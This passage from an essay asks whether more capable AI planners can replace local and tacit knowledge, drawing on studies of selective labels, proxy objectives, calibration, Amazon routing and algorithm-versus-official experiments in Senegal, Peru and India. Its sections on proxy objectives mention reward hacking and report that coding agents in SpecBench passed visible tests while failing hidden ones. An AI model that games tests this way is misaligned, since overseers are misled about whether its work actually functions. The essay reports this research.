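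Greater capability alone does not remove this fault. In a simulation, the researchers calculated the risk among tested patients exactly, and the ranking still reversed for untested ones. Reweighting the data using the information available to the model did not help, but reweighting it by the true chances of testing, which depended on the hidden information, did.

A capable planner could at least recognise the problem. If it knows that farmers chose where to plant the new crop, it can work out that the crop might fail on anywhere from none to all of the remaining 30 per cent of fields. Planting it everywhere would then average between 3.5 and 5 tonnes, against 4.4 now, so the records cannot show whether overruling the farmers would help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly finds that when judges see more than the records contain,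 the data generally give only a range for how well an algorithm would do.

More data can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in how people decide. A bold farmer may try the new crop on doubtful fields that a cautious one would avoid, and her failures there are informative. The method needs strong assumptions to give an exact answer, a limit noted in the paper. A trial on randomly chosen fields needs far weaker assumptions, but some harvests would be lost.

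### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls an objective misspecified whenever it fails to rank the options in the order people prefer. An objective that scores failure at 0 when it loses 2 tonnes is misspecified because it ranks the new crop above the old one, which people prefer.

A proxy often leaves something out altogether. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that serves a person who cares about several things, all of which compete for limited resources. The machine's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, everything its objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If any omitted thing were above its minimum, the machine could score higher by reducing it slightly and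 using the freed resources for something in its objective, so that state would not be final.

This need not make the person worse off overall, because she may gain more from the counted things than she loses from the uncounted ones. Their second theorem shows that she must lose under two conditions: she cannot stay reasonably well off while anything she cares about rises or falls without limit, and the uncounted things can fall far enough. Fully optimising any incomplete objective then leaves her arbitrarily badly off. In their example of a system that recommends online content, the designers count advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but not diversity or community well-being. Total welfare rises at first and then falls, so early results would look reassuring.

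A proxy objective changes what knowledge is worth to a planner. The German foresters' timber tables worked like an objective that counts only timber. Under that objective, a villager's knowledge of medicinal plants has no value, so a planner that calculates perfectly will never ask about it.

Adding the missing item to an optimiser's objective does not always protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent trained to pursue both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Some ways of trading one against the other still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

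Evidence from programming suggests that greater capability reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which combined the features as real users would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had one, and letting agents search for longer did not reliably close it.

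The hidden tests checked only what the written instructions already required, so a strong model could work out from the text what the visible tests had missed. A planner that knows a lot about farming might likewise guess that a failed harvest does more harm than the loss of the grain, but it could not guess how much one family owes the seed merchant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, in their model, a person gains from being able to revise the objective, but only if she sees the results as they come in.

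### Training text

Language models learn mostly from the part of human knowledge that somebody wrote down and developers could collect. Jiang, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context*, report that web pages make up more than 80 per cent of Dolma, a large open collection of training text, and academic papers less than 3 per cent. Environmental measurements are also concentrated in North America, Europe and East Asia. Advice based on these sources can be wrong elsewhere. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, note that sound farming advice for one region can be disastrous in another with different soil, climate or rules.

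Oral knowledge is the clearest gap in what AI models learn. The essay *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* argues that models miss much of what people pass on by speech and practice, or in languages with little digital text. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) says the same of many Indigenous traditions. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation and a fellow at Queen's University, told Axios that consulting Indigenous communities is slow and costly for American companies trying to beat Chinese ones.

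It is harder to say how much this distorts a model's answers. *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a 2024 study of ChatGPT's advice on restoring ecosystems. Indigenous and community experience made up 2 per cent of the answers. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and nobody knows what the right share would be. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, found that models did worst on African and Asian subjects, whatever the model's maker or size.

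But *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models invented more figures about rich countries than about poor ones. This is probably because the models went wrong most often on the most detailed figures, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, and those exist almost only for a few rich countries. A test built from recorded facts cannot measure how much a model misses that was never recorded.

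How much a more capable planner helps depends on why the knowledge is missing. A larger model remembers more of what people have written, and a search tool lets it look up the rest. Fanuel and colleagues' system draws only on documents from verified local farm-advice services. But Jiang and colleagues note that a search cannot find measurements that nobody made.

Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, sort knowledge by what a model must do to get it. The model can look up what is in documents, but it has to ask experts for what they never wrote down, such as who in an organisation can help get a new product approved. If no expert knows the answer, somebody has to run an experiment. The scheme depends on experts being able to answer when asked, so it has no obvious place for tacit knowledge.

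### Confidence that is right only on average

A planner that is well calibrated overall can still discount a local warning because its starting estimate is badly wrong for that district. A planner is calibrated if the things it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Suppose it puts the flood risk of every field at 30 per cent, which is the true average across two districts of equal size. In the hills 10 per cent of fields flood, and in the valley 50 per cent. A valley farmer whose warnings are 60 per cent accurate says that her field will flood. The planner raises its estimate from 30 to 39 per cent and plants the new crop anyway. If it had started from the valley's true rate, it would have reached 60 per cent and planted the old crop.

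*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains that the usual repairs cannot fix this because they adjust all cases with the same confidence score in the same way. Stricter standards require a system to be calibrated within many groups at once, but someone must first record outcomes for each group.

Language models show a similar weakness when judging what they know about local events. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models how likely they were to answer questions correctly, then compared this with how often they did. On English trivia, the average gap was 0.195 (about 20 percentage points) for GPT-5.4 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, raised the gaps slightly, to 0.205 and 0.122. On 201 questions about local events that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, the gaps were 0.421 and 0.378.

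Claude's confidence was much more accurate than GPT's on trivia but only slightly more accurate on local questions, so good general calibration did not carry over to local knowledge. Both models did better when they judged their confidence after answering, with errors of 0.287 and 0.255. Kale cautions that the local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways too, so locality may not explain the whole gap. The local facts had also been printed in newspapers, where a model with a search tool could often find them, while a farmer's knowledge of her own fields is harder to get.

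Correcting a model's confidence does not supply the knowledge it lacks. *RegioZH* (2026) tested GLM, a Chinese model, on regional varieties of Chinese and found that it often assigned high confidence to wrong readings. A standard correction, which softens all the model's probabilities by the same factor, cut the calibration error for Hong Kong from 0.21 to 0.07, but the model still misread the expressions.

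The correction is still useful because a planner can use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for information. Kale notes that developers already use confidence scores to decide when a system should look something up or ask the user. If the planner in the example were as confident about the valley as it is about the hills, it would not ask the valley farmers, whose answers could change what it plants.

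## Can a more capable AI collect the knowledge itself?

A planner could try to infer what the valley farmers know from records and from what they do, instead of asking them. If AI becomes good enough at this, Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot would be much weaker. Some economists now argue that this will happen, and companies have already tried this kind of inference with delivery drivers and customer-support staff.

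### The calculation debate reopened

Hayek's 1945 essay was part of an argument among economists about whether a central office could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that it could not, because factories and machines would have no market prices if nobody owned them privately. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Hayek answered that no board could ever have that information.

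Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, treat Hayek's answer as dependent on the technology of his time, so AI may change it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a franchise. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so she makes it only if she expects a good share of the proceeds. Her share is her Shapley value, the average of what she adds across every order in which the three could join the business.

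Suppose some extra effort would add £6 when the manager and headquarters run her café together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that gain she could get without headquarters, so if α is 0.5, she could get £3. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the £6 grows when headquarters directs both cafés.

If she owns her café, she joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders and adds £3. In a sixth of them, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager and adds £6. Averaged over all the orders, these amounts come to £1.50 and £1, or £2.50 together. In the remaining third, she joins last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so those orders don't affect the comparison.

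If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to work with until headquarters joins, so the £1.50 disappears. But the £6 becomes £6 × λ, and a sixth of that is £λ. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if λ exceeds 1 + 3α, which is 2.5 here. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns more, so central ownership produces more in total above this threshold. It can also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

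Hayek's argument can be modelled as a limit on what headquarters can own. If only the manager can hold the knowledge of her neighbourhood, and her café earns nothing without it, headquarters may own both cafés, but with only one manager on its side the other café earns nothing. λ therefore no longer multiplies the £6. The manager's incentive is £1 if headquarters owns her café and £2.50 if she owns it, while headquarters' incentive is the same either way, so local ownership is now better whatever the size of λ.

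If AI can copy her knowledge to headquarters, the restriction no longer applies and the first comparison does again. Central ownership is then better only if λ is large enough. The model assumes that AI can copy the knowledge, so it is not evidence that AI can.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a second limit, on how much a headquarters can attend to. With N similar cafés, of which it can handle only K, central ownership is better if

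λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed 2.41 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.20 if it can handle all 100. AI would raise K even if it learned nothing new about any neighbourhood.

Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and managers at head office chose what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

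These cases show that head offices can take over local decisions, and that some did so profitably long before modern AI. They are weaker evidence that the head offices had absorbed what shopkeepers knew, because large chains also grow by buying cheaply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that sales data can now match a shopkeeper's knowledge of a customer's fondness for peppermint ice cream. But a till records only what people bought, not what they would have bought if the shop had stocked it. The farmers' records of the new crop had the same gap.

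They accept some exceptions. People still do better on rare cases with little data, some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer, and the public may insist on human judges. They expect fewer cases to depend on human skill as AI improves.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well decentralize decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, he points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as its skill in marketing and supply, is held at headquarters, while local staff follow a manual. An AI that copies headquarters' skills would let a café owner forecast demand and plan her stock on her own. In the model, this means a higher α, and raising α from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the threshold for λ from 1.6 to 2.8.

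Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge flowing outwards, but think coordination will matter more where local units depend heavily on one another. This remains unsettled because nobody has measured the model's α or λ for an economy with such AI. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. One reason to share them is that everyone in the model wants to maximize the same total. A ministry and a farmer may disagree about what a harvest is for, and copying the farmer's knowledge of the field would not resolve that.

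### What the Amazon routes taught

Delivery drivers often depart from the routes that software gives them. They know things the software does not, such as which roads are hard to use in bad traffic, where to park, and which stops go well together (MIT News, *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*). In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a contest to capture this knowledge.

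*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers took in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, with about 145 stops each. Contestants saw the actual order of stops for 6,112 routes. They had to predict the order for the other 3,072, all of which Amazon rated as high quality. A perfect match scored 0, and a random order scored about 0.92.

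The winners were three mathematicians and computer scientists. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, explain that they began with the fastest route and added rules that they found in the drivers' behaviour. On 1,107 of the published routes, the score improved as follows:

| What the program used | Score |
|---|---|
| Travel times only | 0.070 |
| Also: finish one delivery zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
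| Also: visit zones in the order of the most similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also: follow patterns in the zones' code numbers | 0.020 |
| For comparison: the driver's real order of zones | 0.005 |

The winners scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, against 0.0353 for the runners-up. So the best program predicted the drivers' routes much better than travel times could, and most of its remaining error was in the order of the zones.

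The AI may have learned partly from Amazon's software, not only from drivers. Amazon draws the zones and gives them codes such as A-2.1D. In one route the driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then turned back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, which looks more like a computer's plan than a driver's habit. Drivers started from routes that Amazon had calculated but did not publish. Cook and colleagues think the large patterns probably came from Amazon's software and the small adjustments from the drivers.

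A team at Amazon's cloud-computing arm found further signs of this. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a program to predict the next zone code from the codes before it. It scored 0.0374, which would have put it third in the challenge. The program treated zones with the same code as the same zone, even when they were hundreds of kilometres apart, and training a separate model for each place made little difference. Since it did this well without knowing which city it was in, it probably had not learned where to park.

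The winners did gain from copying past routes at the same depot, so part of the order was specific to the place. But the data cannot show whether that part came from drivers or software. Cook and colleagues also found too few repeated stops and streets to learn anything about a single address. Amazon has far more routes and might learn more.

More recent work has looked for rules that people can read. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, returned to the Amazon data and cut the score from 0.0633 to 0.0533, still well behind the 2021 winner. Their more instructive test used an invented factory planner with an unstated rule of never making more than five products at any plant. A program that considered limits of this kind worked out the rule from 500 past plans and then predicted new plans almost exactly,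 while one that considered only returns and production time gave every factor the same weight and predicted badly.

A planner can therefore learn an unspoken rule from behaviour if it considers rules of the right kind and its data include whatever the rule depends on. Companies that record both the plan and what workers did instead have a better start than the Amazon contestants, because they can see what people changed. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) applies this idea to logging lorries, whose planners follow unwritten rules about weather, roads and equipment.

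### Spreading the best agents' habits

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found clearer success in customer support. It studied more than 5,000 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, and suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Inexperienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

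The best agents may not have been able to explain what made their replies work, like the physician who could spot early syphilis. But the chat logs recorded what the customer wrote, what the agent answered and whether the answer solved the problem, so the system could learn from the results. Few workplaces record all three. Customers also brought the same problems repeatedly, while a farmer may see her lowest field flood once a year.

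The knowledge was at least partly tacit, but not very local, since a good way to calm an angry customer works in many conversations. The agents could also ignore suggestions that didn't suit the customer, so the study measured people working with the system, not the system alone. The experts' small loss of quality may mean they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than their own ideas. If so, the system was spreading their habits while slightly weakening their judgement.

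### When the driver's route is just longer

Behaviour can also contain mistakes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million deliveries over six months in Shanghai. They did not know what route, if any, the couriers' software had suggested, so they estimated travel times from past deliveries and calculated the fastest order for each courier's remaining stops.

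Couriers went to the calculated next stop only 47 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time when they had 14 or more parcels left. They tended to choose the nearest stop, even when that made the whole trip longer. The researchers estimated that the median route would take 54 per cent longer than the fastest one.

That figure uses the calculation's own estimates, which make almost any departure from the fastest route look like a loss. A fairer test is whether the couriers knew something about traffic that the estimates missed. If they did, their routes should have taken less time than predicted, but the median route took 51 per cent longer. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the couriers had no better information about traffic and simply liked quick wins.

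Their reading is plausible, and the difference between new and experienced couriers fits it. Couriers with more than 11 days on the job chose routes that averaged 83 per cent above the fastest, against 125 per cent for newer ones. The medians were almost the same, so the experienced couriers did better mainly by avoiding the worst routes. But nobody drove the calculated routes, and those might also have taken much longer than predicted. The data also left out the customers and the parcels, so a courier who saved a flat for the evening because its tenant worked late would appear to have made a mistake.

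Amazon's drivers also took 12.9 per cent longer than they needed to, or about 23 minutes a route. Cook and colleagues inferred that the drivers were respecting constraints that travel times don't show, but the extra time could also mean that they chose inefficient routes. A company could test this by randomly assigning some couriers to the calculated route and others to their own, then comparing finishing times, failed deliveries and complaints. If the drivers' routes do no better on any of these measures, a planner that ignores them isn't discounting useful knowledge.

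A planner that copies couriers without such a test would learn their bad habits along with their knowledge. Amazon partly guarded against this by grading routes for driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and testing the contestants only on the best routes.

### What more computing cannot supply

How much a more capable AI can collect depends on why the knowledge is missing. The case that it can help is strongest for records that never reach the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to programs that now read vast paper archives. Such a program could turn the notebook in the rice farmer's drawer into a table of sowing dates and harvests. Someone in her family would need to explain the field names and the size of a basket, but that wouldn't take long. The main obstacle is that somebody has to hand over the notebook.

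Things that people could say but nobody asks about are harder to collect, because there may be a great many of them. The states Scott describes reduced people to a few standard figures partly because no office could read millions of different answers. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that language models can now process large numbers of such answers without forcing them into standard categories.

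The paper's example is the Kula Ring, in which people of the Trobriand Islands crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of trades would make this look pointless, but a written account can explain that the objects gave their owners status. The paper argues for a position and reports no test of it.

The strongest objection is that people withhold what others may use against them. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) concerns a delivery firm whose drivers record in an app whether each delivery succeeded. Some report failed attempts they never made. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, drivers did this more often when the customer was unlikely to complain and a next-day delivery was likely to succeed. The drivers used what they knew about their customers to decide which records to falsify.

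A more capable planner might spot the false reports by comparing many drivers, but the drivers could then change what they report. Li calls this adversarial co-evolution, in which people keep adapting to whatever the system does. In the café model, a manager who owns her café and alone knows her neighbourhood gets £2.50 from her extra effort. If headquarters copies her knowledge and takes over the café, she gets £1.50 when λ is 1.5. In the model, headquarters gets her knowledge as soon as AI can copy it, but a real manager might keep it to herself to avoid this loss.

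When tacit knowledge shows in behaviour, a planner can collect only as much of it as its instruments record. Suppose two fields look the same in all of a planner's data, but one floods because of a blocked drain underground. Any program, however powerful, will give both fields the same forecast. More computing may show that 30 per cent of such fields flood, but not which ones. Similarly, a computer with the physician's diagnoses and his patients' blood tests, but no view of their eyes, could have confirmed that he was usually right but could not have replaced him.

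Greater capability still helps indirectly. A better program may find a trace of the drain in satellite images nobody had thought to check, or work out which sensor would be worth buying. Li expects automation to absorb this operational metis, and engineers can also reduce the need for it. Li repeats a comparison from software engineering, that a pilot needs to know less once a shipping channel has been dredged.

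Knowledge that exists only in a continuing practice, such as this year's turns at the canal, is hard to collect for a different reason. No sensor can detect it before the neighbours meet. Li makes the stronger claim that putting such constitutive metis into a formal rule destroys it. He distinguishes missing information, which more data can supply, from disagreement about what the information means, which only the people involved can settle. In his example, an oncologist has to judge whether a daughter who presses for aggressive treatment is voicing the patient's wish or her own grief.

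One of Li's cases shows how easily the two get mixed up. He reports that cancer specialists rejected up to half of the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology because it had not accounted for patients' other illnesses, locally available drugs, insurance or treatment preferences. Someone could have entered most of this information as facts. Only the preferences might have required asking the patient, and many patients could have stated theirs in a sentence.

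Li's claim also combines a point about knowledge with a point about responsibility. He says a diagnosis signed by a doctor is a different social act from the same diagnosis by a program. That may be a good reason to want a doctor, but it does not show that the program knows less. A system that took part in the family's conversation would hear the wishes take shape as the doctor did. Li answers that a machine cannot be sincere, but this too is more about whether people should trust the machine than about what it could learn.

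A narrower problem remains, but it still matters to a planner. If the planner predicts this year's turns from past ones and announces them before the neighbours meet, the neighbours may never discuss whose pump has failed or who has had a death in the family. The forecast might match last year's pattern perfectly, but nobody would learn what the meeting would have changed.

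## What happened when algorithms replaced the judgement of officials?

Nobody drove the calculated routes in Shanghai, so the data could not show whether couriers knew something those routes missed. Some governments have tested their own officials' judgement by giving part of a task to an algorithm or a lottery and leaving the rest to officials. Four such experiments covered tax audits and property valuation in Senegal, enforcement cases in Peru and pollution inspections in India. Officials did better in three, and an algorithm did much better in the other. The same tax administration ran both experiments in Senegal and got opposite results.

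### Choosing which firms to audit

A tax office can audit only some firms each year, so it matters which ones it picks. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018) describes a trial in Senegal in which inspectors selected some of the year's audits and a risk score was used to select about as many. The score combined warning signs from tax returns, customs records and government contracts. Some flagged firms whose returns disagreed with other people's records, such as a firm that declared fewer sales than others reported. Others flagged firms that looked unusual for their size and sector, for example because of low profits.

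Inspectors proposed their firms without seeing the algorithm's choices. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the algorithm's ranking. The trial included 317 full audits, which teams carry out. The tax authority picked 166 of the firms and the algorithm picked 167, with 16 firms on both lists. The trial also included 798 shorter desk audits, 202 of them on firms the researchers drew at random.

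For desk audits, the inspectors and the algorithm chose very different firms. In early slides from the research programme Economic Development and Institutions (EDI, 2018), the algorithm's choices averaged 95 on its own risk scale, compared with 33 for the inspectors' choices and 25 for firms drawn at random. Either the inspectors were using signs that the score left out, or they were choosing little better than chance.

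The audit results suggest that the inspectors' judgement had some real basis. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas et al., 2026) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to conduct audits selected by the algorithm than those they selected themselves. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

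An earlier abstract of the same study, from September 2025 (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*), gave 18 points and 89 per cent. Neither abstract explains the change, but 89 and 47 per cent are probably the same gap measured against different baselines. If the inspectors' audits detected 189 francs of evasion for every 100 that the algorithm's audits detected, the inspectors found 89 per cent more than the algorithm, and the algorithm found 47 per cent less than the inspectors. The earlier abstract probably reported the inspectors' lead as if it were the algorithm's shortfall. The small change from 18 points to 17 must have some other cause. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, checked the study for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in its main section. This shows that the results follow from the data and the code,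 though not that every choice in the analysis was the best one.

The findings had already changed more than this before 2025. In *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues found that evasion rates were equal in the two groups and that the inspectors raised larger fines because they picked larger firms. In an abstract from April 2024, Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected a similar amount of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. Late results may explain part of the shift, since the study's files include audit records dated March and May 2022, after the 2022 paper came out. The finding deserves caution because it moved from a rough tie to a gap of nearly half. The inspectors' lead in audits actually conducted is steadier, as it appears in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions.

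The 2024 abstract reports that the firms' recorded characteristics cannot explain that lead. Inspectors may have known that some of the algorithm's firms had closed or had nothing left to collect, or they may have preferred the cases they had proposed. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) mention that 80 per cent of the tax inspectors surveyed favoured using data to choose audits, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

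The reason inspectors conducted fewer of the algorithm's audits matters because an audit detects nothing unless someone conducts it. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors conducted 70 per cent of their own audits and 53 per cent of the algorithm's, and that every completed audit found the same amount. The algorithm's list would then yield 24 per cent less, about half the reported gap, even though its firms were no worse. If inspectors had good reasons to shelve those cases, that difference reflects their judgement, but if they shelved them out of preference, the experiment overstates what they knew.

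The study also tested a better algorithm, which would have raised detected evasion only moderately. *README* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the study's code, identifies the algorithm as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

### Valuing houses in Dakar

Senegal's tax administration registered and valued properties in the region around Dakar between June 2021 and April 2023. Owners pay a yearly tax on the rent a property could earn, but most rental agreements are informal, so the administration had no usable record of rents. Knebelmann and colleagues randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, into two equal groups.

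In one group, officials valued each property themselves. They asked the occupants about the rent and used their judgement if they got no answer or an unlikely one. In the other group, officials entered eighteen features visible from outside, such as the garage and the type of cladding, and a formula calculated a value that the officials did not see. In those neighbourhoods, the researchers also applied a "pure rule" that ignored everything the officials had entered.

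To find out who was right, the researchers hired licensed property assessors to value 4,916 properties. They fitted the formula to these valuations:

ln(value) = α + β ln(built area) + γ(floors) + the property's features + a neighbourhood effect.

The neighbourhood effect raises or lowers the value of every property in an area by the same proportion. The pure rule drops the features and uses only the building's size and location. It still accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in the assessors' values, compared with 90 per cent for the full formula.

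Officials' valuations differed from the assessors' by about 8.5 million CFA francs on average. The formula that used officials' entries was off by 4.7 million, 45 per cent less, and the pure rule by 3.7 million, 56 per cent less. The pure rule, which was shorter, was more accurate because officials entered many features wrongly. Cladding type caused the most trouble, probably because the form offered six kinds and telling them apart takes expertise.

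The officials' mistakes favoured the rich. Officials typically valued the cheapest fifth of properties at 83 per cent of market value and the most expensive fifth at 23 per cent. By law, owners of the most expensive fifth should pay 8.6 per cent of the yearly rental value in tax. They would have paid 1.7 per cent under the officials' valuations and 6.6 per cent under the pure rule. The errors also depended partly on luck, as 34 per cent of the variation in their size came from which official visited.

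Officials undervalued expensive properties even when no owner was there to bribe them. When researchers showed 166 officials a photograph of an expensive house, with its neighbourhood, and asked what it would rent for, their average guess was only 31 per cent of the true value. In the field, they undervalued expensive properties about as much when they had not met the owner as when they had. The officials seem not to have known that end of the market. Fewer than 5 per cent of them owned property, and the tenants among them paid an average rent in the bottom 5 per cent of market values. They also guessed about 31 per cent lower for the same photograph when told that the owner was retired. Many of them thought it unfair to tax retired people, so some of this may have been a favour.

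Local information did help with cheap properties, where officials who had met the owner or visited a rented property came much closer to the formula's accuracy. The pure rule was more accurate even in the cheapest fifth, but it tended to value these properties too high, at about 124 per cent of market value, while officials tended to value them slightly too low. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government that especially wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners could use officials for the cheapest fifth and the pure rule for the rest. Poorer owners might agree, since 63 per cent of those in the cheapest fifth said they would rather have an official value their property.

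The formula in Dakar got its knowledge from people, so its success was not a victory of computing over local knowledge. The assessors had worked in 97 per cent of the neighbourhoods before, and they earned ten times the officials' daily fee. The formula copied what they knew about the worth of each neighbourhood and applied it to properties they had never visited. The officials were temporary staff with four days of training, so the experiment in effect compared the knowledge of local experts, spread by a formula, with the guesses of beginners.

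This also means that the assessors supplied both the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it. If they shared a bias, the formula would have copied it and scored better for doing so. The researchers guarded against this by refitting the formula to values that owners and tenants reported in surveys. These versions were much less precise but still did better than the officials, although the difference was statistically significant only for the median error.

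The administration could have kept only its best officials instead. When the researchers removed the 77 least accurate, about four in ten, the rest no longer did significantly worse than the formula that used officials' entries. That test is generous to the officials, because it picked the good ones by the same valuations it then judged them on. The officials did know a little that the formula lacked, since adding their valuations as an input raised the share of predictions within 30 per cent of the assessors' value from 58 to 63 per cent.

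### Dealing out cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, prosecutes firms that break environmental rules. It must drop any case that its legal analysts don't finish by a deadline. In 2023 it hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a backlog. Team leaders normally decide who gets which case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes what happened when an algorithm assigned cases to some of the analysts instead.

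The algorithm sorted cases by economic sector, shuffled them at random and divided them as evenly as possible among the analysts in that sector. It put the most urgent cases first and used an optimiser to decide how many each analyst had time for. It repeated this with 100 different shuffles, and the agency kept the assignment with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. But the planned finishing dates depended only on a case's sector and complexity, not on the analyst's skill, so the agency's choice did not depend on whether hard cases went to the analysts best able to handle them.

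The final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The agency kept the algorithm's case lists for 56 randomly chosen analysts. For the other 39, it erased the lists and asked managers to assign the cases. By the end of December, analysts had finished 44.1 per cent of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8 per cent of those that the algorithm assigned. The overall completion rate was 40.4 per cent. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that the algorithm lowered the completion rate by about 5 percentage points, or about 40 of its 833 cases. Fines and appeals showed no difference, so managers did not seem to gain speed by sacrificing quality.

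The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. If the method of assignment made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about 7 times in 100. The agency also cancelled more lists in the managers' group, which shrank from 46 to 39, than in the algorithm's group, which shrank from 58 to 56. If the cancelled lists belonged to slow analysts, the managers' results would look better than they should, though the analysts left in the two groups were similar in age, education and experience. Managers also had fewer people to look after than usual, so they could have taken more care over each.

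The most likely explanation for the gap is that managers matched hard cases to experienced people. In the managers' group, experienced analysts' cases were 15 points more likely to be complex than those of less experienced analysts. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points. The algorithm did worse than the managers by about 1 point on simple cases and by 9 to 10 points on complex ones. In another analysis in the paper, with slightly different adjustments, the difference between simple and complex cases was smaller and could be due to chance. Ferreira and Cermeño León also do not report the most direct test, which is whether experienced analysts finished more of the complex cases when the algorithm assigned them.

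The study describes what managers knew as soft information, such as who writes well and who is reliable under pressure. Some of that may be tacit. But the fact that explains the result, an analyst's years of legal experience, was in the agency's staff records, and the algorithm did not use it. This was partly because the agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts. The designers discounted legal experience even though they could have added it to the formula once the staff arrived.

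The experiment also showed analysts a suggested date for each stage of the work on some randomly chosen cases, which they were free to ignore. Cases with dates were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time. The gain was 5 points in the managers' group and almost zero in the algorithm's group. Some of it may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones. But in the managers' group, analysts with more dated cases also finished more cases overall, which hints that the dates did more than change the order of work. It is only a hint because managers chose who got the dated cases and may have given them to their better analysts.

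### Inspecting factories in India

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India whose staff normally decide which plants to inspect. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random rather than by an algorithm. Those plants complied with pollution limits only slightly better than the others, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

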